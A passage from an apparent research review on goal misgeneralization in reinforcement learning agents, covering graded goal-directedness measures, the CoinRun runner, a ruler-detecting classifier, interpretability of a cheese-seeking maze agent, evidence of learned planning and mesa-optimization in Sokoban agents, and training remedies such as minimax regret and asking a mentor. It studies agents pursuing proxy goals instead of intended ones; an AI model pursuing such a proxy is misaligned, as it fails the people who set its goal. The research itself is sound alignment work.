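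### Measuring goal-directedness by degree

Other researchers replace the yes-or-no question with a score. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, also start from Dennett and ask how well the hypothesis that a system is seeking a particular reward predicts its actions, compared with random guessing. They call their measure maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). For a policy π that chooses among k actions at each step, it is

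MEG(π) = max_β E_π [ Σ_t ( ln π_β(a_t | s_t) − ln(1/k) ) ]

Here a_t is the action taken in state s_t, and π_β is a model policy that seeks the reward with competence β. At β = 0 the policy acts at random, and at high values it almost always takes the best action. The measure uses whichever β best predicts the system's actions, so a clumsy system can still count as somewhat goal-directed.

In MacDermott and colleagues' example, a mouse can go left or right, with cheese on one side. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it −1. Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best model has β = ln 2 and gives that choice a probability of 80%, so the average log-probability of its predictions is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing scores ln 0.5 = −0.69, and the difference, 0.19, is the mouse's MEG. A mouse that always went to the cheese, or always avoided it,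 would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions, because its behaviour would be completely predictable.

A system always scores zero for a reward it cannot affect, and it scores lower for an easy goal than for a hard one. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal area in a small grid called CliffWorld, the best policies' scores fell because more of the possible policies would reach the goal.

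One would calculate the runner's MEG twice in levels with moved coins, once for collecting the coin and once for moving right. A low score for the coin and a high score for moving right would be a graded form of goal misgeneralization. In the training levels, both rewards would predict the runner's behavior about equally well. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure applies only to the conditions in which one observes the system. Citing the CoinRun work, they suggest that changing the environment could separate true goals from spurious ones, but they leave this to future research.

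A further difficulty is that a system may fail to achieve a goal because it lacks skill. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, criticize MEG and similar measures for equating goal-directedness with performance. Their own measure is the share of its ability that a system actually uses:

GD = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of its abilities − random score)

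They estimate the abilities by testing subtasks separately. For example, they asked language models to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, whose heights the models could measure only imprecisely. The models often took too few measurements, although they had done better when measuring was the whole task.

In CoinRun, the baseline for this measure would need to be a runner that cannot see the coin, rather than random play. Suppose random play collects 30 of 100 moved coins, and the runner collects 60 but could collect 90 if it used all its skill to get them. The formula gives (60 − 30) / (90 − 30) = 0.5, as though the runner were partly pursuing the coins. If a runner that cannot see the coin would have collected 58, the fairer calculation is (60 − 58) / (90 − 58), or about 0.06.

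Graded measures also capture a weak attraction that the yes-or-no definitions miss. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model navigate small grids, some of which contained a key. When there was no door to unlock, the key was useless, yet the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of the model's wasted moves were towards the key. The model still reached the goal in 98.9% of the runs. By Shah and colleagues' definition, this was not a failure, because the behaviour was consistent with the intended goal.

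Arghal and colleagues then offered the model two equally short paths, one with a useless key on it. The model collected the key 67.3% of the time, compared with about 50% for an agent indifferent between the paths. The key was therefore a minor target, though the model had learned what keys are for from text and the prompt, not from reward in the grid.

In all these examples, the researcher names a goal first. When the goal is unknown, another version of MEG searches a set of possible rewards for the one that best predicts the behaviour, though the researcher still has to choose the set or the variables that the rewards may depend on. In the experiment that ranked 24 maze objects, Brown and Young (2026, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*) instead tested only whether an agent's choices were consistent with each other. In their model, consistency means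 that odds multiply. If an agent prefers a cross to a ring by 3 to 1 and a ring to a circle by 2 to 1, it should prefer the cross to the circle by 6 to 1.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such measure can be objective. One of their reasons is that a goal can be described more or less specifically. A mouse that runs to the cheese may be after this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and one can always add conditions. They conclude that a score shows only how well a formal model fits the system. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) questions the division between agents and non-agents, since one can generally interpret the same system as an agent in many ways.

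The permeable wall experiment partly answers the argument about description. "Move right" and "reach the wall" seemed to describe the same goal until the experiment made them predict different actions. In principle, a similar test can distinguish any two descriptions that predict different actions in some possible level. But the number of possible descriptions is unlimited, and an agent's behaviour in the levels tested so far may not be enough to predict what it will do in the next one. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, derive theoretical bounds on such predictions, even for agents that they assume act on an internal model of the world.

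### The classifier that looks for rulers

Shah and colleagues cite a study in which researchers noticed that their skin lesion classifier was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler. They say this can be interpreted as goal misgeneralization, with detecting tumours as the intended goal and detecting rulers as the goal the classifier pursues. They interpret other classifiers similarly, such as one that identified wolves by the snow in the background. The ruler classifier is a hard case because it does not move, plan or affect the next image it receives.

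By Shah and colleagues' own definition, classing this error as goal misgeneralization needs more evidence. The classifier's behaviour is consistent with a goal of detecting rulers only if it detects them well, which "more likely" does not establish. It must also be capable of detecting tumours. It would meet this condition if a little tuning on photographs without rulers made it accurate. If it had never learned what tumours look like, the error would be a capability failure. Shah and colleagues list its capability only as detecting image features, which is too general to show whether it can detect tumours.

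Langosco and colleagues consider it difficult to separate goals from capabilities in supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples. In reinforcement learning, they say, capabilities roughly correspond to understanding how the environment works and goals to understanding the reward. An agent can be able to get over a pit and still head for the wrong place. A classifier has no environment to get through, so no comparable skill remains intact when it gives the wrong label.

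The same difficulty arises in their formula. The classifier might be seeking a reward for labels that match the presence of a ruler, or it might be following the rule "if there is a ruler, answer malignant". Both explanations predict the same label for every photograph, so the choice between them depends only on the priors. In a maze, by contrast, a single goal square explains an agent's different moves from hundreds of starting points.

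MEG can score the classifier, since MacDermott and colleagues designed it to cover classification as well. Suppose a classifier always follows the ruler, and the two diagnoses are equally common. If the presence or absence of a ruler correctly indicates whether the lesion is malignant in 90% of the training photographs, the classifier's MEG is 0.69 for matching the ruler and 0.37 for matching the diagnosis. In a test set where the two are unrelated, its MEG is still 0.69 for the ruler but falls to 0 for the diagnosis, which shows that the classifier follows the ruler.

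The classifier's labels are weaker evidence that it has a goal. MacDermott and colleagues warn that every deterministic policy gets the maximum goal-directedness score when measured against its own actions. The classifier's actions are its labels, and whether a label matches a ruler is little more than a fact about the label. The classifier also scores zero for any goal that concerns the rulers themselves, because its labels cannot add a ruler to a photograph or remove one.

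### The definitions applied to the three cases

The verdicts for the memorized route are for a policy that starts away from its usual place. The verdicts for the graded measures are expectations based on the behaviour, not published scores.

| Definition | CoinRun runner | Ruler classifier | Memorized route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langosco and colleagues: reward-seekers explain the behaviour better than fixed rules | goal misgeneralization if the rewards include moving right; possibly a fixed rule if they include only places | undecided, since both explanations predict the same labels | capability failure |
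| Shah and colleagues: competent at another task and capable of the intended one | goal misgeneralization, if a little tuning would make it collect coins | goal misgeneralization, if it detects rulers well and a little tuning would make it detect tumours | capability failure |
| Hubinger and colleagues: internal search with a represented objective | depends on the network; the run does not settle it | generally no objective | no objective, since replaying a route requires no search |
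| MacDermott and colleagues: how well a reward predicts the actions | high for moving right, low for the coin | high for matching the ruler, low for the diagnosis once the two separate | close to zero for any destination |
| Everitt and colleagues: share of its abilities used for a goal | low for the coin, if the baseline allows for accidental contact | low for the diagnosis, if it is able to recognize tumours | no meaningful score, since it lacks the ability |

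## What the network of a maze agent represents about its goals

Watching an agent play cannot show whether its network contains anything like a goal. To find out, researchers examined the network of another of Langosco and colleagues' agents, a mouse that learned to find cheese in mazes. They found parts of the network that track the cheese and redirected the mouse by changing them. They did not find similar parts for the corner of the maze, where the mouse goes when it does not go to the cheese.

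### A corner that always held the cheese

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to move a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese, which was always in the upper right corner. The mouse starts at the bottom left, and the agent sees an image of the whole maze. When they placed the cheese at random in new mazes, the mouse ignored it and went to the upper right corner.

They also trained agents with the cheese at a random spot inside a square region in that corner, up to 16 squares wide. The wider the region, the better the agents became at finding cheese anywhere in the maze. But the agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. Langosco and colleagues found this somewhat surprising, since the exact corner is a poor guide to the cheese once the region is several squares wide.

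In CoinRun, moving 2% of the coins was enough to change most of the agents' behaviour. The maze result may differ because a mouse that first heads for the upper right loses no reward in training. The cheese is always somewhere in that region, so the mouse only needs to respond to it over the last few squares. A CoinRun agent that runs right, by contrast, loses reward whenever a coin lies off its path.

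### Predicting when the mouse takes the cheese

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies the agent that Langosco and colleagues trained with a region five squares wide. The agent's network has 3.5 million weights and no memory.

These mazes have no loops, so there is only one direct path between any two squares. The paths to the cheese and to the corner usually run together at first and then split at a "decision square". Mini and colleagues ran the agent in 10,000 random mazes and kept the 5,239 runs in which the maze had a decision square and the cheese lay outside the training region. The agent reached the cheese, the intended object, in 71.4% of these runs. In some of the others, it reached neither the cheese nor the corner.

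Always guessing "cheese" would therefore be right 71.4% of the time. To do better, Mini and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of measurements, here three distances, into a probability. They tested its predictions on runs they had held back.

| Distances used | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| none (always guess "cheese") | 71.4% |
| all three | 82.4% |
| all except cheese to corner, in a straight line | 75.9% |
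| all except decision square to cheese, in steps | 81.9% |
| all except decision square to cheese, in a straight line | 81.7% |

The mouse was less likely to take the cheese when any of these distances was longer. Using all three to predict its choice between cheese and corner removes over a third of the prediction errors, so the choice is far from random.

Mini and colleagues emphasize the straight-line distance from the decision square. Because of the walls, this distance does not determine how far the mouse has to walk, so its influence suggests that cheese attracts the mouse more when it looks close. The evidence for this is modest. Leaving it out lowers prediction accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points, and the distance is closely correlated with the number of steps. Among 13 agents trained with regions from 3 to 15 squares wide, it had no effect in three and a slight opposite effect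 in a fourth. The other two distances had effects in the same direction in all 13. The agents trained with regions one or two squares wide never went for cheese outside the upper right corner.

### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

About halfway through the network, the image has become 128 grids of 16 by 16 numbers, called channels. Each position in a grid corresponds roughly to a place in the maze. When Mini and colleagues moved the cheese around, the high values in 11 of the 128 channels, including channel 55, moved with it.

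A pattern that follows the cheese need not affect what the mouse does. To test whether it does, they swapped the channels' contents between mazes:

1. Run the network on maze A with the mouse at the decision square, and note the most probable action.
2. Run it on a different maze, B, and record the 11 channels.
3. Run it on maze A again, overwrite those channels with the values from maze B, and let the later layers finish the calculation.

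If the channels carry only the position of the cheese, the swap should change nothing when both mazes have the cheese in the same place. When the positions differ, the mouse should act as if the cheese were where it is in maze B. Across 200 mazes, the most probable action changed in 40% of cases when the positions differed and in 11% when they were the same. The channels therefore carry the position of the cheese, along with some other information about the maze, to the part of the network that chooses actions.

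A second measurement makes that other information look more important. Mini and colleagues averaged the change in action probabilities over every open square of 30 mazes. The swap changed them by 1.26% when the cheese positions were unrelated and by 0.88% when they matched, so most of the effect did not depend on the cheese. They acknowledge that this dependence is weaker than they would expect if the channels tracked only the cheese. Still, 11 randomly chosen channels showed no such difference (0.54% and 0.60%). The averages are small partly because most squares lie in corridors, where the agent has little to decide.

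### Redirecting the mouse with one number

Mini and colleagues then inserted a false cheese position into the network. They picked a square in the maze and set the activation at the matching position in channel 55 to +5.5 whenever the network chose an action. The mouse often went towards the chosen square and ignored the real cheese. The edit changes one of the 32,768 activations in that layer and none of the network's weights.

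To measure the effect, they removed the cheese and calculated how strongly the edited policy favoured the direct path to each square. For a path of t steps, the measure is

P = [π(a₀ | s₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × … × π(aₜ₋₁ | sₜ₋₁)]^(1/t)

where π(a | s) is the probability of the correct move a at square s. Taking the t-th root gives an average probability per step, so that long and short paths are comparable. In mazes 13 squares wide, P averaged 0.647 with the edit to channel 55 and 0.695 with a smaller edit to all 11 channels.

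If P is 0.647 on a ten-step path, the mouse has only about a 1.3% chance (0.647¹⁰) of walking it without a wrong or wasted move, though it may still arrive after some detours. These figures are therefore not success rates. The edit also works less well the further the chosen square is from the path to the upper right corner, much as the mouse is less likely to go to real cheese that is far from that path.

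Putting real cheese on the chosen square attracted the mouse more strongly than any of the edits. Mini and colleagues infer that the network has other cheese-seeking circuits that they did not find.

### Is it a goal or a map?

The swaps and the +5.5 edit don't show that the 11 channels hold a goal rather than information that a goal would use. If the channels only marked where the cheese is, and the rest of the network used that location to choose moves, changing them would still send the mouse to the wrong place.

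Another of Mini and colleagues' experiments is evidence for the map. They recorded all 32,768 values with the mouse at the start, once with the cheese in the maze and once without, and called the difference the "cheese vector". Subtracting this vector at every later step made the mouse much less likely to turn towards the cheese. In many mazes, the mouse behaved just as it did when the cheese was absent. The vector from one maze also worked in another, provided the cheese was within about two squares of its original position.

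Adding the cheese vector, however, did not make the mouse seek cheese more. If the vector represented how strongly the cheese attracts the mouse, one might expect adding it a second time to increase the attraction. If it only represents the presence of cheese at a certain place, adding it again would have little effect. This isn't conclusive, since the later layers may have reached the limit of their response.

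Mini and colleagues also built a vector for the corner. They altered a maze so that the mouse could reach a point further up in the right-hand corner, and subtracted the original maze's values from the altered maze's. Adding this vector drew the mouse towards the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the mouse away. The vector also contains every other difference between the two mazes, such as the open path itself.

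All 11 channels track the cheese, which the designers wanted the mouse to reach. Nobody has identified channels that represent the corner, the proxy goal, as a destination, although this agent is a case of goal misgeneralization because it heads for the corner.

### What CoinRun detectors could and could not show

Researchers studying CoinRun had already encountered the gap between detecting an object and pursuing it. For *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton and colleagues first tried a standard method for visualizing what a given part of a network detects, which adjusts random noise until that part responds strongly. It produced only featureless clouds of colour, so they labelled the detectors using patches from real game images instead.

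Even these labels are approximate. The component that responded to coins also responded to a white square in the top left of the image, which this version of the game displays when the agent is moving right at full speed. Coins never appeared in the left half of the images, so one component could represent both without ambiguity.

Hilton and colleagues tested their buzzsaw label by changing the weights so that later layers no longer received the labeled component. Over 10,000 levels, deaths from buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while other deaths hardly changed. When they left the network alone and made the buzzsaws invisible, deaths from buzzsaws rose to 32.20%. The network must therefore have had other ways of detecting buzzsaws, just as the maze agent had other ways of responding to cheese.

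This test works for buzzsaws because they appear in many places, but the coin and the long wall always appear together. Hilton and colleagues give the example of a critic whose estimate should rise by 2% when the end of the level comes into view. It could add 1% for the coin and 1% for the wall, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall. The total is the same in ordinary levels, so a positive response to the coin is weak evidence of what the agent will do once the coin moves.

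Hilton and colleagues also compared networks trained on different numbers of levels. On average, two researchers judged 20% of the components interpretable after training on 100 levels and 84% after 100,000. The ratings were subjective, and Hilton and colleagues call the proposed link between variety in training and interpretable features highly unproven. If the link holds in mazes, it could explain why a detector for the upper-right corner is hard to find in the network. The network needed a detector for the cheese, which moved around within its region during training, but may not have needed one for the corner, which was always in the same place.

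If a policy is small enough to read, there is no need to search it for detectors. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes a method for training a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions, by reinforcement learning. In one grid game, the goal was always in the top right corner during training and the lava never moved. Reading the tree showed in advance that the policy would fail if these positions changed, and in the tests the agent got stuck. The work presents this as goal misgeneralization, but getting stuck is closer to a capability failure.

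### Several goals, or a drift and an attraction

Mini and colleagues conclude that the maze agent pursues different goals in different situations. It pursues the cheese when the cheese is near and the corner otherwise. The evidence for this reading is that the same network can reach either place through mazes it has never seen, and that three distances largely predict which it will choose. Adding the corner vector while subtracting the cheese vector also produced both effects at once, which suggests that the network handles the two influences at least partly separately.

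A simpler description is that the mouse drifts towards the upper right and turns towards the cheese when it is close enough. This also predicts that distance matters and that the influences of the corner and the cheese can change separately. It would explain why the mouse sometimes ends up at neither, and why, in one maze that Mini and colleagues illustrate, it stopped short of the corner until they added the corner vector. An agent that had switched to the goal of reaching the corner should have gone all the way.

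The drift also fits the training better. The cheese was always in a region five squares wide in the upper right, and reaching the corner earned nothing unless the cheese was there. The agent could therefore get reward reliably by going to the upper right and then to the cheese, but not by going to the corner alone. On this account, the agent learned one procedure with two stages, which look like rival goals only when the cheese lies outside its usual region.

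Brown and Young's maze agents pursued more of the test objects when they had been trained on goals with more distinct features. One could describe these agents as having more goals, but a model that adds up a value for each feature predicted their choices well. A similar model that adds up the mouse's attraction to the upper right and to nearby cheese might predict its behavior equally well in Mini and colleagues' study, but Mini and colleagues did not compare such a model with one that switches between goals.

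Under Shah and colleagues' definition, the mouse's trips to the corner count as goal misgeneralization whichever description is used, because the mouse reaches the cheese in most mazes and so is clearly capable of the intended task. The cheese-tracking channels are not evidence of the internal search that Hubinger and colleagues require, because a network that reacts to each image separately could also use them.

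### Plans in agents without a built-in planner

Other agents provide better evidence of internal search, although behaviour alone is again weak evidence of it. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) describes agents that had memory but no world model built in by their designers. These agents returned to earlier places and explored more when uncertain, but learned rules of thumb could produce the same behaviour.

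Knowledge found inside a network may not guide the agent's actions. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) changed single details of scenes in the game Crafter and concluded from the critic's responses that the critic had learned how the game works. But in CoinRun, the critic valued the wall highly, and the actor still ran through it. Arghal and colleagues decoded a rough map of the grid and several planned moves from their language model agent. The agent's actions were broadly consistent with the map, but that doesn't show that the map produced them.

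Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, went further by changing the plans they found. Their agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares but can't pull them, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. The network has a memory and repeats its calculation three times before each move, but it has no built-in model of the game or planning procedure. They say that an agent plans if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets the result influence what it does.

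The researchers trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity. For each square of the board, one probe predicted whether the agent would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. Another predicted the agent's own steps in the same way. Both did far better than similar classifiers that saw only the board. Together, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to marked squares. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the predicted routes became more accurate, as one would expect if the network was still working on its plan.

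The researchers then built 200 levels in which the agent could walk either a short or a long route, and another 200 in which it could push a box along either. The agent normally took the short route. They altered the network's activity to represent "never" on squares along the short route and the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. Depending on which layer they changed, the agent solved 90% to 99% of the first set by walking the long way, and 56% to 81% of the second by pushing the box the long way. Random changes of similar size succeeded in about 30% of the first set and 4% to 32% of the second. The internal routes therefore influence the agent's actions.

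*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of how a similar network builds these routes. Individual channels encode the squares from which a box or the agent will move in a given direction. The network starts short pieces of route at the boxes and at the marked squares, then extends them step by step until they meet. An obstacle produces negative values that travel back along a route and erase it. If two routes remain, the one with the stronger values suppresses the other. Erasing what 59 of these channels had carried over from the previous step cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to the remaining 37 channels cut it by 10.5%.

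Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that this agent is a mesa-optimizer, with an internal planning process and a learned value function. The evidence for the planning process is strong, but it is less clear that the network explicitly represents an objective, as Hubinger and colleagues' definition of a mesa-optimizer requires. Each step reduces the training reward by 0.1, but the values along a route do not fall with the route's length. The network usually prefers the shorter route only because the pieces of that route meet sooner, and the researchers made it take the longer one. Part of what looks like the network's objective is therefore a side effect of how its search runs.

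Both Sokoban agents push boxes to the squares their designers intended, so neither study shows a plan aimed at a proxy goal. One could look for such a plan by training a Sokoban agent with every marked square in the same corner, then moving the squares. If the network still began its routes from the old corner, it would be planning towards a proxy goal. If it began them from the marked squares but the agent still drifted to the corner, something other than the plan would be causing the error.

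## Training methods that make agents pursue the intended object

Editing a network's activity can redirect a mouse agent while it plays, but the old behaviour returns when the editing stops. Other remedies change what the agent learns, or let a second agent choose some of its actions. If a remedy could work only on an agent that has a goal, its success would also be evidence that the agent had one.

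### Levels that separate the two goals

Moving 2% of the coins in training was enough to change the behavior of most CoinRun agents, but the designers had to know that the coin's position mattered. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied a training method that does not require designers to know the proxy goal.

V^R(π; θ) is the average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, that a policy π earns in level θ under the intended goal R. A level is "distinguishing" if at least one policy that is best for the proxy goal R̃ falls more than C short of the best possible score for R. "At least one" matters because many policies can be equally good for the proxy goal. For example, if the proxy goal is to reach the corner of a maze and walls close off that corner, no policy can reach it, so all policies tie as best for the proxy goal, including those that ignore the cheese.

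Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β their share afterwards. Let ε be how far below the best possible average training may stop. Reinforcement learning normally aims for the highest average reward over the training levels. The first theorem states that if α ≤ ε, some policy π is best for the proxy goal in the later levels and satisfies both of these conditions:

V^R(π; training levels) ≥ best possible − ε

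V^R(π; later levels) < best possible − βC

The first condition implies that training can accept this policy, and the second implies that the policy then does badly at the intended goal. The proof is that the policy loses nothing in ordinary levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most α.

The alternative is to train on regret, which is the gap between the best possible score in a level and the score the policy gets:

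G^R(π; θ) = max_π′ V^R(π′; θ) − V^R(π; θ)

An algorithm called the adversary looks for the mixture of levels Λ in which the policy's regret is highest, and the policy trains on that mixture. The aim is to make the worst-case regret as small as possible:

min_π max_Λ G^R(π; Λ)

The second theorem states that a policy within ε of this minimum satisfies, for every mixture of levels Λ,

V^R(π; Λ) ≥ best possible − ε

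A policy that observes the whole level could in principle play every level perfectly, so the minimum worst-case regret is zero. A policy whose worst-case regret is at most ε also has regret of at most ε on any mixture of levels, including the levels it encounters after training.

In a hypothetical example, a mouse scores 1 for reaching the cheese and 0 otherwise. The cheese is in the corner in 99 of 100 training levels, and a policy passes training if its average score is within 2% of the best possible average, which is 1. A policy that always goes to the corner averages 0.99, so it passes. If the cheese is somewhere else in 90% of later levels, the same policy averages 0.10.

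An adversary would find that this policy has no regret in 99 of the levels and a regret of 1 in the remaining one, so it would present only that level. The regret there is 50 times the tolerance, and training could not stop until the mouse reached the cheese in that level at least 98% of the time.

The first theorem shows only that a proxy-following policy can survive training. Whether training produces that policy depends on the biases of the network and the algorithm, which the theorem does not account for.

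The second guarantee is weaker when the agent cannot see the whole level, as in CoinRun. Suppose cheese lies behind the left door in one level and the right door in another, and the two levels look identical from outside the doors. No policy can be best in both, so some regret always remains. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) points out that once the policy reaches the lowest achievable bound on its regret, the adversary keeps choosing levels where the policy cannot improve further. The agent may then stop learning in other levels where it could still improve.

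### Three games with mice

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested these ideas in three games set in mazes 13 squares wide. For comparison, they trained agents in the usual way, on levels drawn at random from a fixed mixture.

| Game | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Distinguishing levels needed in ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | reach the cheese | reach the top left corner | about 10% |
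| Cheese on a Dish | reach the cheese | reach the dish | about 1% |
| Keys and Chests | open chests | collect keys as well as open chests | about 10% |

Agents trained on fewer distinguishing levels still scored well in ordinary levels. In distinguishing levels, they went to the corner or the dish, or collected more keys than they could use. Their low scores there were therefore not due to a general loss of skill.

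The researchers approximated minimax regret with two existing methods. Prioritized level replay stores levels with high estimated regret and trains the policy only on those. ACCEL does the same, but also makes small random changes to the stored levels and keeps the new versions if their regret is high. In the main experiments, these changes could add a wall or move the mouse but could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, so ACCEL could multiply these rare levels only after it had found one.

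Both methods require the best possible score in each level. The researchers either calculated it exactly with a program that solves the maze or estimated it as the highest score the agent had achieved there. Such a program is rarely available outside simple games, so the results with exact scores indicate how well the methods could work with a better estimator.

In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method led the mouse to the cheese when 1% of the levels were distinguishing, while ordinary training needed 10%. ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three games at every nonzero share tested, including one level in 100,000. Regret-based training took about twice as long as ordinary training in the two cheese games, because the adversary needs extra play to evaluate levels.

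Longer ordinary training was a poor substitute for regret-based methods. In Cheese on a Dish, when 0.1% of levels were distinguishing, the agents gradually stopped going to the dish after 200 million steps. With fewer such levels, 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training did not match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

The clearest failure came in Keys and Chests, where ACCEL did worse than ordinary training when it had to estimate regret from past scores. Ordinary levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, while distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests. With so few chests, an agent is unlikely to get a high score in a distinguishing level by chance. If it has never done well in a level, the estimate treats its poor score as close to the best possible, so the adversary passes over the levels that would correct the agent.

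Choosing levels with the lowest score instead of the highest regret failed because it favored impossible levels. In Cheese in the Corner, about 80% of the levels the adversary stored were mazes where the mouse could not reach the cheese, compared with 18% of ordinary levels. The mouse almost never received a reward and did not learn to play ordinary levels. Choosing by regret avoids this because the best possible score on an impossible level is zero, so every policy has zero regret there.

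Even successful methods left some failures. In tests that moved the cheese from square to square within a fixed maze, some regret-trained policies missed it in certain positions.

These methods assume that the agent can train in distinguishing levels and that the reward in those levels is correct. When the training mixture had no distinguishing levels, ACCEL succeeded only if its random changes could create them, for instance by moving the cheese to any square. By allowing such changes, the designers had again chosen to vary the cheese's position. The assumption about reward is harder to check because designers are most likely to miss errors in situations that rarely occur. An adversary that selects levels for high regret could then concentrate training on levels where the reward is wrong.

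### Learning from levels without reward

Armstrong and colleagues at the company Aligned AI tried to avoid using reward from levels where the coin had been moved. Their method, ACE, first collects examples of rewarded and unrewarded situations in ordinary CoinRun levels. The agent then plays the first 50 steps of 50 levels with moved coins without reward, mostly moving right.

ACE compares the new images with the old ones and produces two candidate reward functions. Both fit the ordinary levels, but one rewards reaching the right-hand end and the other rewards getting the coin. The algorithm is proprietary, so the published description omits how it arrives at this pair. Armstrong and colleagues classify ACE as a diversification method. Such methods train several models to fit the same labelled data in different ways and then choose between them.

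One option is to train a "prudent" agent on the average of the two rewards, so that it tries both to get the coin and to reach the end. The other is to show a person two images, one typical of a high score under each reward, and have them pick the one that shows the intended result. The agent then trains for 100,000 steps in changed levels, using ACE's estimate of the coin reward.

| Agent | Coins collected in 50,000 changed levels |
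|---|---|
| Script that moves right at random | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| Prudent ACE agent | 65.42% |
| ACE agent after a person's choice | 71.70% |

Armstrong and colleagues describe the last result as more than a fourfold improvement, because the ACE agent beat the script by 16.20 points and the standard agent beat it by 3.63. The script is a crude baseline, so the ACE agent's 12.57-point gain over the standard agent is more informative. The ACE agent's extra training was only 0.05% as long as the standard agent's training, so better general skill is unlikely to explain much of the gain. The ACE agent also went back for a coin in a level where the standard agent kept jumping against the wall.

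The ACE agent still failed to collect 28.3% of the coins. Armstrong and colleagues did not report how well an agent does when trained on moved coins with the real reward, so it is unclear how much of this shortfall comes from an imperfect reward estimate and how much from the difficulty of the levels. The person's choice, though only a single answer, also provides information about the intended goal. Without that choice, the prudent agent achieved half the gain.

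Armstrong, a co-founder of the company, told Fortune (2023) that he saw good progress even with half as many unlabelled levels, and that the company hoped to need none. But without any changed levels, nothing in the images would distinguish the coin from the end of the level. The method would need some other basis for favouring coins, such as prior knowledge of what people usually want in a game.

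### Asking a more capable agent

An agent that cannot learn the right goal in advance might still notice that something has changed and ask for help. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* tested this using a second agent, trained with moved coins, that supplied actions on request. The paper compared rules for asking for help across 1,000 changed levels and judged each rule by how many coins the agent collected for a given amount of help.

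Five of the rules based the decision to ask for help on how uncertain the agent was about its next action. All five did better than no help, and about equally well, but asking at random moments did significantly better. Agents using the uncertainty rules mostly waited to ask until they had reached the far wall, whereas random requests also came earlier, when the helper could still steer the agent to the coin without turning back.

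The researchers then tried Deep-SVDD, an anomaly detector that learns to enclose familiar observations in the smallest possible sphere and flags new ones that fall far from its centre. One version received the game image and another the activity of the layer just before the agent's output. Both did better than the rules based on uncertainty, but neither beat random requests. The requests based on the agent's internal activity came throughout the level and had no visible connection to the coin.

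To see how much better a rule could be, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train another network to decide at each step whether the ordinary agent or the helper should act. This network had access to the changed levels, so its results show what is possible but don't offer a practical remedy. When it received the game image, it selected the helper 11.4% of the time with a coin present and never without one. When it received only the ordinary agent's internal activity, it selected the helper 6.1% of the time with a coin present and 13.4% without one. This second version had learned to select the helper near ledges, where many of the coins lay. Both versions far outperformed selecting the helper at random.

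The researchers conclude that the ordinary agent does not represent the coin internally, which would explain why moving the coin did not make the agent uncertain. But asking for help near ledges already worked well, so training put little pressure on the network to detect a faint trace of the coin. Training a probe to detect coins from the agent's internal activity would test the conclusion more directly.

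Plaut, who took part in this research, reported in February 2026 in the research agenda *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* that sophisticated detectors did worse in CoinRun and the mazes than the simple rule of asking for help when a level was taking a long time. This rule needs no representation of the coin, but it cannot prevent the agent from running past the coin. That does little harm in CoinRun, where the agent can turn round, but it would be a serious weakness wherever the first mistake is irreversible.

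The helper in these experiments had learned where to go by training with reward in the changed levels. An agent that asks for help therefore gets information about the intended goal from the helper's training rather than its own.

### Remedies that work with or without a goal

Abdel Sadek and colleagues designed minimax regret training to address proxy goals, but their second theorem limits how much reward a policy can lose in any level, whatever the cause, and its proof never uses the proxy goal. A policy that had memorized one route would also have high regret in levels where that route fails, so the adversary would choose those levels, just as it chooses levels with the cheese outside the corner.

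The first theorem does not require a goal inside the network either. Its proof builds a policy level by level, choosing a behaviour in each level that is best for the proxy, so the policy could be an enormous table of moves. "Proxy goal" here means a reward function that the researchers use to describe the policy, and the policy need not contain or use it.

ACE comes closer to addressing goals directly, because it produces two candidate rewards and a person chooses between them. But these rewards are part of the training procedure, and an agent trained on the coin reward could learn either to plan a path to the coin or only to move towards coins when it sees them. The idea of training several models that fit the same data also comes from supervised learning, where researchers use it on classifiers that have no destination. Similarly, training on advantages weakened habits that depended on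 the agent's own location, even though the agent was not pursuing a wrong object.

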